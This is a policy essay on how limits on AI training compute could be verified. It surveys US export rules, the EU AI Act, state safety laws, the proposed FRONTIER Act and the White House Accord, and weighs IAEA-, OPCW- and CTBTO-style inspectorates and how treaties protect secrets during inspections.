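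"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's conversion of this threshold to about 750 H100s. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, that many chips would take about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. The rule therefore applies to clusters far smaller than a frontier training run needs.

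A customer could still stay under the threshold by splitting its demand among providers. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work, so a customer might rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected providers. Training one model across them would be slow and awkward, but the customer could easily run ten separate experiments. BIS would have to combine the records of all ten providers to notice.

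According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a chip exporter must obtain and keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. These checks are like the ones banks carry out. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping the chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can use this arrangement to collect information in countries where its agents can't enter a building.

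The checks mostly concern who the customer is, but two provisions also concern what the customer runs. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, so a provider that relies on the exemption has to know what its customer is running. The rule also covers the use of rented chips to train models for restricted companies (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). Cloud providers will therefore have to start sorting some of their customers' workloads. An auditor of a limit on research needs the same kind of sorting, in much more detail.

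Cloud providers have the engineers and billing records to check how much compute their customers use. But they earn money from those customers, and their records don't cover developers that own their data centres. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department, through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), proposed that American cloud providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when one of them trains a large AI model. A similar duty for domestic customers would give a verifier a record of rented compute that doesn't come from the developers themselves.

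BIS also has weaknesses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026. None had shipped by then, so an estimate of China's stock based on licences would have been nearly 880,000 chips too high. The chairman of a House committee made the records public, including the figures for Tencent (150,000) and Alibaba (75,000). Companies that give a regulator confidential data will worry that a politician could publish it.

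BIS's independence is also open to question. Lau and colleagues relay a New York Times report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer in Singapore, for months on suspicion of smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The department added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies in November 2026. BIS (2026) also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the remote-access rule.

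The agency's rules carry heavy penalties. American export law applies to the chips themselves, so a foreign data-centre operator can be liable even if it only hosts a tenant's servers. According to Mondaq, the maximum civil fine is about $370,000 or twice the value of the violation, whichever is greater. For a violation involving 750 H100s at $40,000 each, the maximum would be $60 million. Criminal penalties go up to $1 million and 20 years in prison.

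### Electricity and data-centre reports

Energy agencies collect less sensitive data, which companies might be more willing to share. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use every year. A 500-kilowatt site could hold about 400 H100s. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports as well as their power use, according to The Vanguard USA.

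The Malaysian combination is more useful to a verifier than either number alone. Suppose a data centre declares 10,000 H100s, which need about 14 megawatts with servers and cooling. Running continuously, they would use at most 123 gigawatt-hours a year. If the site reports 250 gigawatt-hours, it has other equipment, very poor cooling or chips it hasn't declared, and an inspector has a reason to visit.

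A data centre's annual energy total can't show whether its chips were used to train a model or to answer customers' requests. Many data centres host several tenants, and the operator may report one figure for all of them. An energy agency could help another verifier choose which sites to inspect, but it couldn't verify a compute limit by itself.

### The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP

Of the AI laws now in force, the EU AI Act comes closest to giving regulators the compute figure that a verifier needs. Article 51 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the threshold is cumulative, a developer can't avoid it by splitting one model's training into several smaller runs.

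According to the summary in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also keep technical documentation that includes the compute used for training and the known or estimated energy consumption. Two weeks is long compared with the run, since 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. However, the duty can begin before training does, when the developer plans the compute.

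The provider supplies this figure, and the Commission has to decide whether to believe it. The Commission's AI Office can request documents and other information, a power that Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes as the foundation of enforcement. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model. It can appoint independent experts to do this and demand access to source code. The power to evaluate models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92*. A provider that refuses, or that supplies misleading information, faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

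MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft procedural rules extended the Commission's access to model weights and hosting infrastructure. Experts with access to the infrastructure would be close to the job records that a compute auditor needs, but they would be there to study one model, while a verifier of a research cap has to account for all of the company's compute. The AI Act also applies to models that a provider places on the European market, so a company might never have to report a model that it trains and uses only for its own research. Nor does the Act require companies to report what share of their compute went to research.

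### State laws that audit safety procedures

American states use compute mainly to decide which companies a law covers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. None of these duties requires a company to state how much compute it used, so the public learns at most that the total was above 10²⁶.

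New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also covers large developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and requires a published safety framework, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act places its oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The department's staff have long examined confidential records, but it would need to hire people who understand AI clusters.

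Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028 of whether developers follow their safety procedures. The law is useful for a compute limit mainly because it will create a group of auditors with regular access to AI companies. A legislature could later add a compute account to their work more easily than create the profession from nothing.

Two Californian bills from 2025 dealt with AI auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers' safety practices and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as state frontier-safety statutes, but not SB 813 or AB 1405. A register would be useful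 for compute audits too, because anyone can currently claim to be an AI auditor.

### What happened to the federal reporting duty

The United States briefly required companies to report compute figures to the federal government. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report large computing clusters, including their location and total computing power. A verifier could have compared the two sets of reports to check whether the declared runs were plausible for the declared hardware. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and no federal statute has restored the requirement.

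The leading candidate for a new federal law is the FRONTIER Act, which Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. According to the summary from Trahan's office, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places more duties on bigger companies. A developer is "large" if, over the preceding 36 months, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must register with the Commerce Department and have an independent auditor check each year whether it complies with its own safety framework. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, must also retain a licensed verification organisation, which may see unredacted records at any time. Fines go up to $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order.

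A compute auditor would want the same right of access. But the bill, as introduced, directs the verifier to judge whether the company's safeguards against catastrophe are adequate, and doesn't require an account of how the company used its compute.

The non-profit Fathom (2026), which developed the model of licensed verifiers, argues that competition between verifiers will improve their methods, because the government can revoke the licence of any whose work fails. The history of financial auditing gives reason to doubt this, since developers would choose their own verifier and a lenient one might win more clients than a strict one. The bill partly addresses this problem by having Congress's audit office report every year on how independent the verifiers are from the industry. An earlier draft was weaker on this point because, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, it made verifiers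 immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited. Investors, by contrast, can sue a financial auditor. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, quoted by Capitol Releases, called the bill "the strongest federal proposal to date" but asked for clearer audit provisions.

Trahan has since reworked the bill. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version adds disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. An auditor would probably have to measure the compute that goes to automated research to check this, so this version is the closest that federal legislation has come to Dean and Larsen's procedure. Obernolte hadn't signed on to the changes by the start of December. If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new one meets in January, it will lapse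 and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Pre-emption by the federal government

A federal law could also override the state laws before anything equivalent replaces them. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. Trahan's rewrite would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

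President Trump has tried to limit the state laws without a statute. His executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which some state rules would give way to federal law. Congress has been less willing to limit the state laws, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

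Political pressure can still stop a state bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a Republican bill in Utah with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The bill passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House declared its opposition.

In December 2026 the position was as follows.

| Rule | Compute figure for the regulator | Outside check | Status |
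|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Commission may evaluate models on limited grounds | In force |
| California SB 53 | No | None required | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | No | None required | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | Annual audit of safety procedures | Audits start in 2028 |
| 2023 US executive order | Yes, for runs above 10²⁶ operations | None required | Revoked January 2025 |
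| FRONTIER Act | No | Annual audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Not passed |

None of the three speakers on the panel that Keith covered was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

### AI institutes, the White House Accord and embedded evaluators

National AI institutes have the technical staff that the older agencies lack, but most have little legal power. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the developers. At its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), senior officials fired the new head within days of his appointment, according to Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* (June 2026). Staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of a crisis over advanced models and couldn't communicate with other agencies. Companies and foreign states can't rely for long on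 the findings of an inspectorate that its government can suspend like this. A similar concern seems to have shaped the FRONTIER Act. The June draft had CAISI license the verifiers, but the July bill gives that job to a new under secretary of commerce.

The companies have meanwhile agreed to use outside auditors. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord, whose text thezvi reproduces. Each company agrees to run internal safety controls, have an internal team check them, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and appoint a committee of independent directors to receive the reports. When asked whether the accord was binding, Trump called it "morally binding".

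The external auditor's task is to assess whether controls on dangerous capabilities and unauthorised hacking work as intended. The accord doesn't mention compute or specify who chooses the auditor or what happens after a bad report, and no public body inspects the auditors' work. This is roughly how American financial auditing worked before 2002. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and thezvi considers that clause the most important because it gives them practical protection against antitrust complaints. The companies could use those meetings to agree on how to count and label compute.

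The evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could see more than an auditor who visits once a year. They might notice that a team has renamed its project just before a reporting date. But the promises are voluntary, and either company could limit or withdraw access. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a more durable arrangement. It stations its own resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant and moves them to another site after several years so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff. A government could place compute inspectors in AI companies on the same terms if the legislature gave them a right of entry.

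### The objection that chip regulation means surveillance

Critics fear that a state able to track every AI chip will end up watching its citizens. They have raised this objection to Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. Under the plan, chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and submit to inspections. Data centres that train models would publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and let someone verify what code they run. Several critics called this an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon".

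Scott Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published in Astral Codex Ten, compares chip regulation to the rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. American manufacturers of these drugs register and accept inspections, pharmacies have to prove that their stock is secure, and each sale goes into a database that doctors can consult. Xanax still costs about $14 for a month's supply. Alexander, a doctor, admits that the system causes paperwork, missed prescriptions and occasional shortages, but he doesn't think it has made the country a surveillance state. He argues that chips should be easier to regulate because fewer and larger companies make them.

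He also points out that the government has already gone a long way in this direction. In January 2026 the Trump administration imposed conditions on chip sales, including checks on customers and their customers, and tests of the chips by an outside laboratory. Few people objected. Plan A would not require a licence for a laptop. It estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. If production of such devices roughly doubled, the plan might tax them or require a redesign so that they couldn't train AI.

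The comparison is convincing for factories, registries and data centre inspections, which affect a small number of large companies. It works less well for other parts of the plan. Plan A would eventually let either government halt the chips remotely, while nobody can disable a pill after it is sold. The plan would also ban training new open-weight models, which anyone can download, and Alexander accepts that this would be a real loss of freedom.

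The medicine database is also an awkward example for him because it holds individual patients' prescriptions. Its closest equivalent in AI would be a record of what each person asks a model. A chip registry or a check on power use or company-wide compute doesn't need such a record, but the classifiers that Scher considers for prompts and replies would process this kind of information. To meet the objection, a legislature could authorise the registry and the compute audit but require separate approval for any search of customers' messages.

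## Could an existing international inspectorate take on the work?

American officials have no right to enter a Chinese data centre, and neither government would accept the other's regulator to judge its compliance. Three international organisations already do comparable work for other technologies, and China, Russia and the United States belong to all three. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical ones. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), still formally a preparatory commission, runs sensors that detect nuclear explosions.

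| | IAEA | OPCW | CTBTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 180 | 193 | 187 signatories |
| Main method | Material accounts, inspections, seals, cameras | Declarations and short inspections | Worldwide sensor network |
| Yearly activity | About 3,000 field checks at over 1,400 sites | 200 planned industry inspections | Continuous data from about 300 facilities |
| Inspectors | Roughly 280 | On the order of 100 | No standing corps |
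| Yearly budget | €442 million, including €171 million for verification | €80–90 million | About $130 million |

The inspector numbers and the last two budgets are approximate.

### How the IAEA checks a country

The IAEA's right to inspect a country comes from a separate agreement with that state, not from the state's membership. A state without nuclear weapons normally signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material. Many also accept an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and lets them visit places where the state has declared no material, usually at 24 hours' notice. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 191 states had agreements in force in mid-2025, and 144 of them also had a protocol.

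Even with these rights, the agency is slow to rule out hidden activity. According to El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, the IAEA concluded for 2025 that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements. In another 63, it reached this conclusion only for declared material because it was still assessing whether there was anything undeclared. An AI inspectorate would probably also confirm declared compute long before it could rule out undeclared compute.

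For each state, IAEA analysts list the routes to weapons material, estimate how long each would take, and give the most attention to short routes and sensitive materials. The IAEA classes a route of two years or less as "near term". Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped it define a model of a secret facility with standard processing times, so that analysts would use the same assumptions for every state. An AI inspectorate could also analyse routes to a forbidden training run, such as diverting declared chips, renting chips abroad or smuggling them in, but most of these would take weeks or months.

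Design checks are the most useful procedure to borrow. Under the current rule, modified Code 3.1, a state must send the IAEA the design of a nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. An older rule let states wait until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Inspectors compare the drawings with the building during construction. They are doing this at a fuel plant in Japan whose main building won't be finished until 2028, and at an underground store for spent fuel in Finland.

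An inspector who visited a data centre before the racks were installed could see the cable ducts, the power feeds and every point where a fibre leaves the building. Network taps are reliable only if data has no other way out, which is much harder to confirm once the racks are in. Data centres are built so quickly that the company would have to give notice when it decides to build, as the current nuclear rule requires. xAI said it built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days, less than the 180 days' notice required under the old rule.

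Between visits, the IAEA relies on equipment. In mid-2025 it had about 55,600 items, which had cost over €259 million, at its headquarters and in 59 states. Inspectors can check its newer seals on the spot instead of sending them back to Vienna, as they had to with the old ones. A laser curtain detects anyone who enters a storage area, so inspectors don't have to seal each container. Software trained to recognise objects reviews the camera footage from seven facilities in Canada. Much of this would work in a data centre, but a laser curtain around server racks would keep raising alarms, because technicians open racks all the time, whereas spent fuel can sit untouched for years.

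### People and money

The IAEA's introductory course for inspectors takes six months. Eleven new inspectors finished it in the year to June 2025, and another eleven had started. The agency holds many of its courses at working nuclear facilities provided by member states. AI companies or governments would have to offer data centres for training in the same way.

The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots €171.4 million to verification in 2026, or about €57,000 for each of the roughly 3,000 field checks. That figure covers laboratories and analysts as well as travel. Members refused to raise the budget for inflation, although the agency expects its workload to grow. In World Nuclear News' *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role*, Massimo Aparo, the agency's head of safeguards, describes the environment as more "financially strained than ever before".

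An AI inspectorate on the scale of the IAEA's would be cheap relative to the industry it inspected. Anthropic's compute costs ran at nearly $18 billion a year in the first half of 2026, and the IAEA's verification budget is about 1% of that. Nuclear Engineering International reports that IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023. Sending two inspectors to each of 300 data centres for two days a month would take about the same time, 14,400 inspector-days a year.

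### How the OPCW inspects commercial plants

The OPCW is the closer model for inspecting private companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how dangerous they are and how much industry uses them. It also covers ordinary plants that could be converted to make weapons. A plant is covered on this basis if it made more than 200 tonnes of certain organic chemicals in the previous year, or more than 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.

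Companies report to their own government, which reports to the OPCW. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, declarations of past activity are due within 90 days of the end of the year, and plans for the most dangerous chemicals are due at least 90 days before the year starts. An AI developer could likewise declare its planned large training runs and later report what it ran.

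The OPCW then picks plants to visit. For an ordinary plant, the state gets at least five days' notice, and the visit lasts no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to extend it. Inspectors tour the plant, compare it with the declaration and look for signs of banned chemicals. Before the pandemic, the OPCW planned 241 industry inspections a year. For 2024 and 2025 it planned 200 a year, including 130 at ordinary plants. More than 4,000 such plants are open to inspection, so at that rate the average plant would be inspected about once every 30 years.

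The Convention also caps how often one state has to receive inspectors. For ordinary plants and those making the least restricted scheduled chemicals, the yearly maximum is

> 3 + 5% of the state's declared plant sites, or 20, whichever is lower

A country with 300 sites would receive at most 18 visits a year, and one with 1,000 sites at most 20. Applied to data centres, this formula would give the United States the fewest visits per site. Visits would also be far too infrequent, because a large cluster can finish a forbidden run in a month. An AI treaty could copy the random selection and time-limited visits, but it would need many more visits, or equipment that keeps recording between them.

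Chemical companies helped design these inspections and took part in trial runs before the Convention was signed. The OPCW still trains companies and regulators together. Indian Chemical News' *OPCW and Malaysia lead hands-on training to boost chemical weapons inspection readiness* describes a three-day course in Kuala Lumpur that took participants through a mock inspection, from reviewing a declaration to coordinating the visit.

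### A sensor network for everyone

The test-ban treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories, and about nine in ten of these are running. The stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. They send their data to a centre in Vienna, which locates each event and shares the raw data and its analysis with all members. Each government, rather than the centre, decides whether an event was a nuclear test, and a small state can check a large one's claims against the same records. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

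For AI, a shared network could include the landmark servers that measure signal delay, infrared satellite images of data centres and readings from sealed power meters. Malaysia or Kenya would then see the same evidence as the United States and China. But apart from the satellite images, most of the data would come from equipment that the host state could switch off, whereas no government can stop the seismic waves from an explosion at its border. The network could warn that a site had stopped reporting or had grown, but couldn't show what its chips were computing.

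### What can be copied, and what needs new law

An AI inspectorate could adopt most of these procedures without permission. It could also copy the way the IAEA analyses samples. The agency uses its own laboratory and a network of 26 others, including some in China, Russia and the United States, and regularly tests whether their results agree. Similarly, trusted clusters in several countries could rerun the same sample of computing work, so that no government had to rely on a rival's result.

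The legal status of inspectors is also easy to copy. Treaties give them immunity for their official acts and let a state object to particular inspectors. The right to object needs limits, because Iran used it in 2023 to bar several of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors. In a dispute under the chemical convention, members first put questions to the accused state, which has ten days to answer. Any member can then demand a "challenge inspection" at any site, and the Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No state has ever demanded one, even when accusing another of serious violations, so AI negotiators shouldn't assume that states will use a strong inspection right just because a treaty grants it.

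The mandates and access rights of existing inspectorates don't cover AI compute. The IAEA's right to enter a building depends on nuclear material or related activities, and the OPCW's depends on chemicals, so a government could lawfully refuse either agency access to a data centre. Inspectors would also need different skills, since someone who can measure enriched uranium can't necessarily read a training log. Member states would have to approve new posts, and probably higher pay, to recruit engineers whom AI companies also want.

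### Changing a mandate

The obstacle at the IAEA is amending its Statute. Two-thirds of the members voting must approve an amendment, and two-thirds of all members (120 of 180) must then ratify it. A 1999 amendment to enlarge the governing Board still has too few ratifications. The IAEA's programme already includes other verification tasks that states request and the Board approves, including tasks for "nuclear disarmament or arms control agreements". Two governments might argue that a compute limit is arms control, but the Statute ties safeguards to atomic energy, so opponents would have a good case.

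The IAEA has extended its access before without an amendment, through the additional protocol it wrote after inspectors discovered in 1991 that they had missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq. Each state had to accept the protocol separately, and 28 years after the Board approved the text, 47 states with safeguards agreements still had no additional protocol in force. A similar AI protocol would bind only the states that accepted it.

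At the OPCW, a single negative vote defeats an amendment to the Convention. Members have made smaller changes without an amendment. In 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria, over Russia's objection that this exceeded the Convention. That decision still concerned chemical weapons, and a similar vote could not plausibly extend the Convention to AI. The CTBTO can't amend its treaty yet because the treaty isn't in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of China, Russia and the United States.

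Any existing body given an AI mandate would also bring its current disputes to the work. The IAEA's most serious dispute is with Iran. The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of June 2025, after Israeli and American attacks on nuclear sites there. Some inspections resumed, but all field checks stopped in February 2026, according to the Director General's statement to the Board (IAEA, 2026). In June 2026, France, Germany, Britain and the United States said that the agency couldn't account for about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium or draw a conclusion about it for 2025 (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026). Later that month an interim US–Iran accord promised access, but *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports that an Iranian minister denied any plan to admit inspectors. If admitted, they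 would first have to check whether the old seals were intact.

Even an inspectorate with clear legal rights can lose track of the most important material for a year. The IAEA's 35-member Board usually decides by majority, so no single state can block it, but its votes can be divided. When the Board demanded information from Iran in November 2025, 19 members voted in favour, a dozen abstained, and Russia, China and Niger voted against, according to South Asian Daily's *UN atomic agency demands Iran disclose uranium stockpile and restore inspector access*. A finding against a Chinese or American AI developer would probably divide the Board similarly. The Board could then refer the case to the UN Security Council, where China and the United States each have a veto.

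The OPCW's main dispute is with Russia. In July 2025 Dutch military intelligence accused Russian troops of using chloropicrin, a potentially lethal choking agent, in Ukraine (IDSA's *Chemical and Biological News* (2025)). That October the Director-General told the Executive Council that the growing number of allegations worldwide was "of great concern" (OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025)). Russia lost its seat on the Council in 2023. Governments that can't agree on whether someone used a banned gas are unlikely to give the OPCW power over AI.

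### The case for and against an "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, to inspect systems and require audits. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, welcomed the idea a month later. Supporters want a permanent body that builds up expertise, applies one standard to every country and gives small states a vote. It could also keep track of chips when companies move data centres abroad, which would be difficult under a deal between two governments.

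Critics reply that AI has no equivalent of fissile material. A nuclear weapon requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and both are hard to make. Physics determines how much a bomb needs, so inspectors can plan around fixed quantities of 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form or 8 kg of plutonium.

Chips are the best candidate for an equivalent, because few factories make them and inspectors can count them. But the number of chips needed to train a model with a given ability keeps falling. If better algorithms halved the compute required every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years, and a fixed threshold would soon be too high.

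A treaty could deal with this by making the threshold easy to change. The chemical convention lets members change technical annexes without a full amendment, and a proposal passes if nobody objects within 90 days. In 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents to the list of the most dangerous chemicals, 20 months after the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England. The method is sound, though that pace would be slow for AI.

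Detecting violations in time is a harder problem. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month (IAEA (2025)). A large cluster needs about as long for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so an inspectorate with the same goal might discover the run only as it finished. Inspectors who detect a diversion late can still look for the uranium, but by the time they discovered a training run, someone could already have copied the finished model to another country.

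Chips also leave fewer traces than nuclear material. IAEA inspectors found uranium particles at three places that Iran hadn't declared (IAEA (2025)), but a chip that trained a forbidden model leaves no such residue. Chips are easier to divert, too. A chip can switch from customer service to training in minutes, while the low-enriched fuel in a power reactor needs further processing before it can go into a bomb.

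*Verification for International AI Governance* partly answers the critics. It makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers can train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency and that algorithms improve quickly. It still concludes that states could verify rules for computing in data centres after about five years of serious effort, though not today. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, also hold that independent auditors could verify constraints on frontier development. These arguments support an agency that counts chips and monitors data centres more than one that certifies how capable or safe a model is.

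A political objection seems to me at least as serious as the technical one. Nuclear safeguards place the most obligations on states without nuclear weapons. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States choose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection and can withdraw material from inspection. An AI agency would most need to inspect the United States and China. If it copied the IAEA's membership rules, it would inspect countries such as Malaysia closely but let the United States and China choose what it could see.

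### Four designs

The IAEA's voting rules and the Iran dispute make widening its mandate the least promising route, although in theory this would save the most work because the agency already has laboratories, legal immunities and experience of entering sensitive sites. The IAEA could more realistically lend trainers and procedures to another body.

A new agency could have rules written for AI, such as equal inspection of the leading states, thresholds that can change quickly and salaries that attract engineers. It would also need a treaty, a budget and staff whom rivals trust. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that it is hard to find a third-party auditor everyone trusts, and considers this a reason to favour monitoring built into hardware. Such monitoring would leave inspectors with fewer judgements to make, but somebody would still have to install the hardware, test it and rule on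 alarms.

The United States and Russia verified New START, their 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, without an international agency. Each sent its own inspectors to the other up to 18 times a year, and a Bilateral Consultative Commission met in private to settle practical disputes. This arrangement suits a US–China deal, because only two governments have to agree and each trusts its own inspectors. But either side can halt the whole arrangement. Inspections paused during the pandemic and never resumed, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. A bilateral deal would also leave out chips in third countries unless their governments agreed to admit the inspectors.

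Brazil and Argentina have a sturdier bilateral model, a joint agency called ABACC that they set up in 1991 to check each other's nuclear material. Each country's inspectors visit the other's sites, but they work for the joint agency, and the IAEA also checks both countries. A US–China version would have a permanent staff and shared records, and other countries with large data centres could join later. It would need stricter security, because Brazil and Argentina were much less hostile to each other than the United States and China are now.

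The last design is a network of national AI institutes. One has existed since November 2024, linking nine governments and the European Union's AI Office, which don't need a treaty to compare tests. It can develop methods and train people quickly. But its founding members didn't include China, and it has no right to enter a data centre. It could serve as an inspectorate's laboratory network, but it can't replace the inspectorate.

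A joint US–China agency supported by such laboratories looks like the best starting point, because it needs the fewest signatures and covers the two states that matter most. The two governments could discuss it in the dialogue they announced in September 2026.

### From signature to first inspection

| Agreement | Signature | First inspection | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF) | December 1987 | July 1988 | 7 months |
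| New START | April 2010 | April 2011 | 12 months |
| Brazil–Argentina (ABACC) | July 1991 | 1992 | About a year |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | January 1993 | June 1997 | 4 years 5 months |
| IAEA Statute | October 1956 | 1962 | Over 5 years |
| Test-ban treaty | September 1996 | None | Over 30 years so far |

Negotiations come on top of this. They took about a year for New START and more than a decade for the chemical convention.

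The bilateral agreements were faster mainly because they needed only two ratifications. The chemical convention had to wait for 65, but a preparatory commission used the time to hire and train inspectors, who began work within weeks of the treaty's entry into force. The test-ban treaty is still not in force because 44 named states must ratify it and some have not, yet its preparatory body, the CTBTO, has built nearly all of its sensor network. Negotiators of a compute limit could combine a short list of required ratifications with a preparatory body that starts hiring, training and testing equipment on the day of signature.

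## How have arms control treaties protected secrets during inspections?

Before admitting inspectors, a government has to consider what else they might learn. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles has also seen how someone could attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this risk is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. Fear of cheating alone can't explain why such agreements are rare, because a state could always dispel that fear by letting the other side look anywhere at any time.

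### Enough access, but not too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state could arm in secret and another monitors it. The first state keeps to a deal only if it expects to lose at least as much by cheating as it expects to gain. Leaving out a small discount for delay, that requires

> (s + d × (1 − s)) × B ≥ s × G − c

where *s* is the chance that a secret programme succeeds within a given period, and *d* is the chance that the monitor detects a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. *B* is the benefit of the deal, which the cheat forfeits in either case. *G* is the gain from successful arming, and *c* is the cost of the programme.

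Suppose *B* is 20, *G* is 100 and *c* is 1. If the programme has a 10% chance of success in each period, the monitor needs at least a 39% chance of detecting it. If the chance of success is 20%, the required chance of detection rises to 94%. A compute limit is closer to the second case, since a large cluster can finish a forbidden run in a month.

The inspected state also sets an upper limit on monitoring. If inspections reveal enough to help the other side win a war or an arms race, that side may prefer to break the deal and use what it has learned. Suppose this happens once access allows 60% detection. The two states can then agree on detection between 39% and 60% to enforce limits on the slow programme, but they cannot agree on limits for the fast one.

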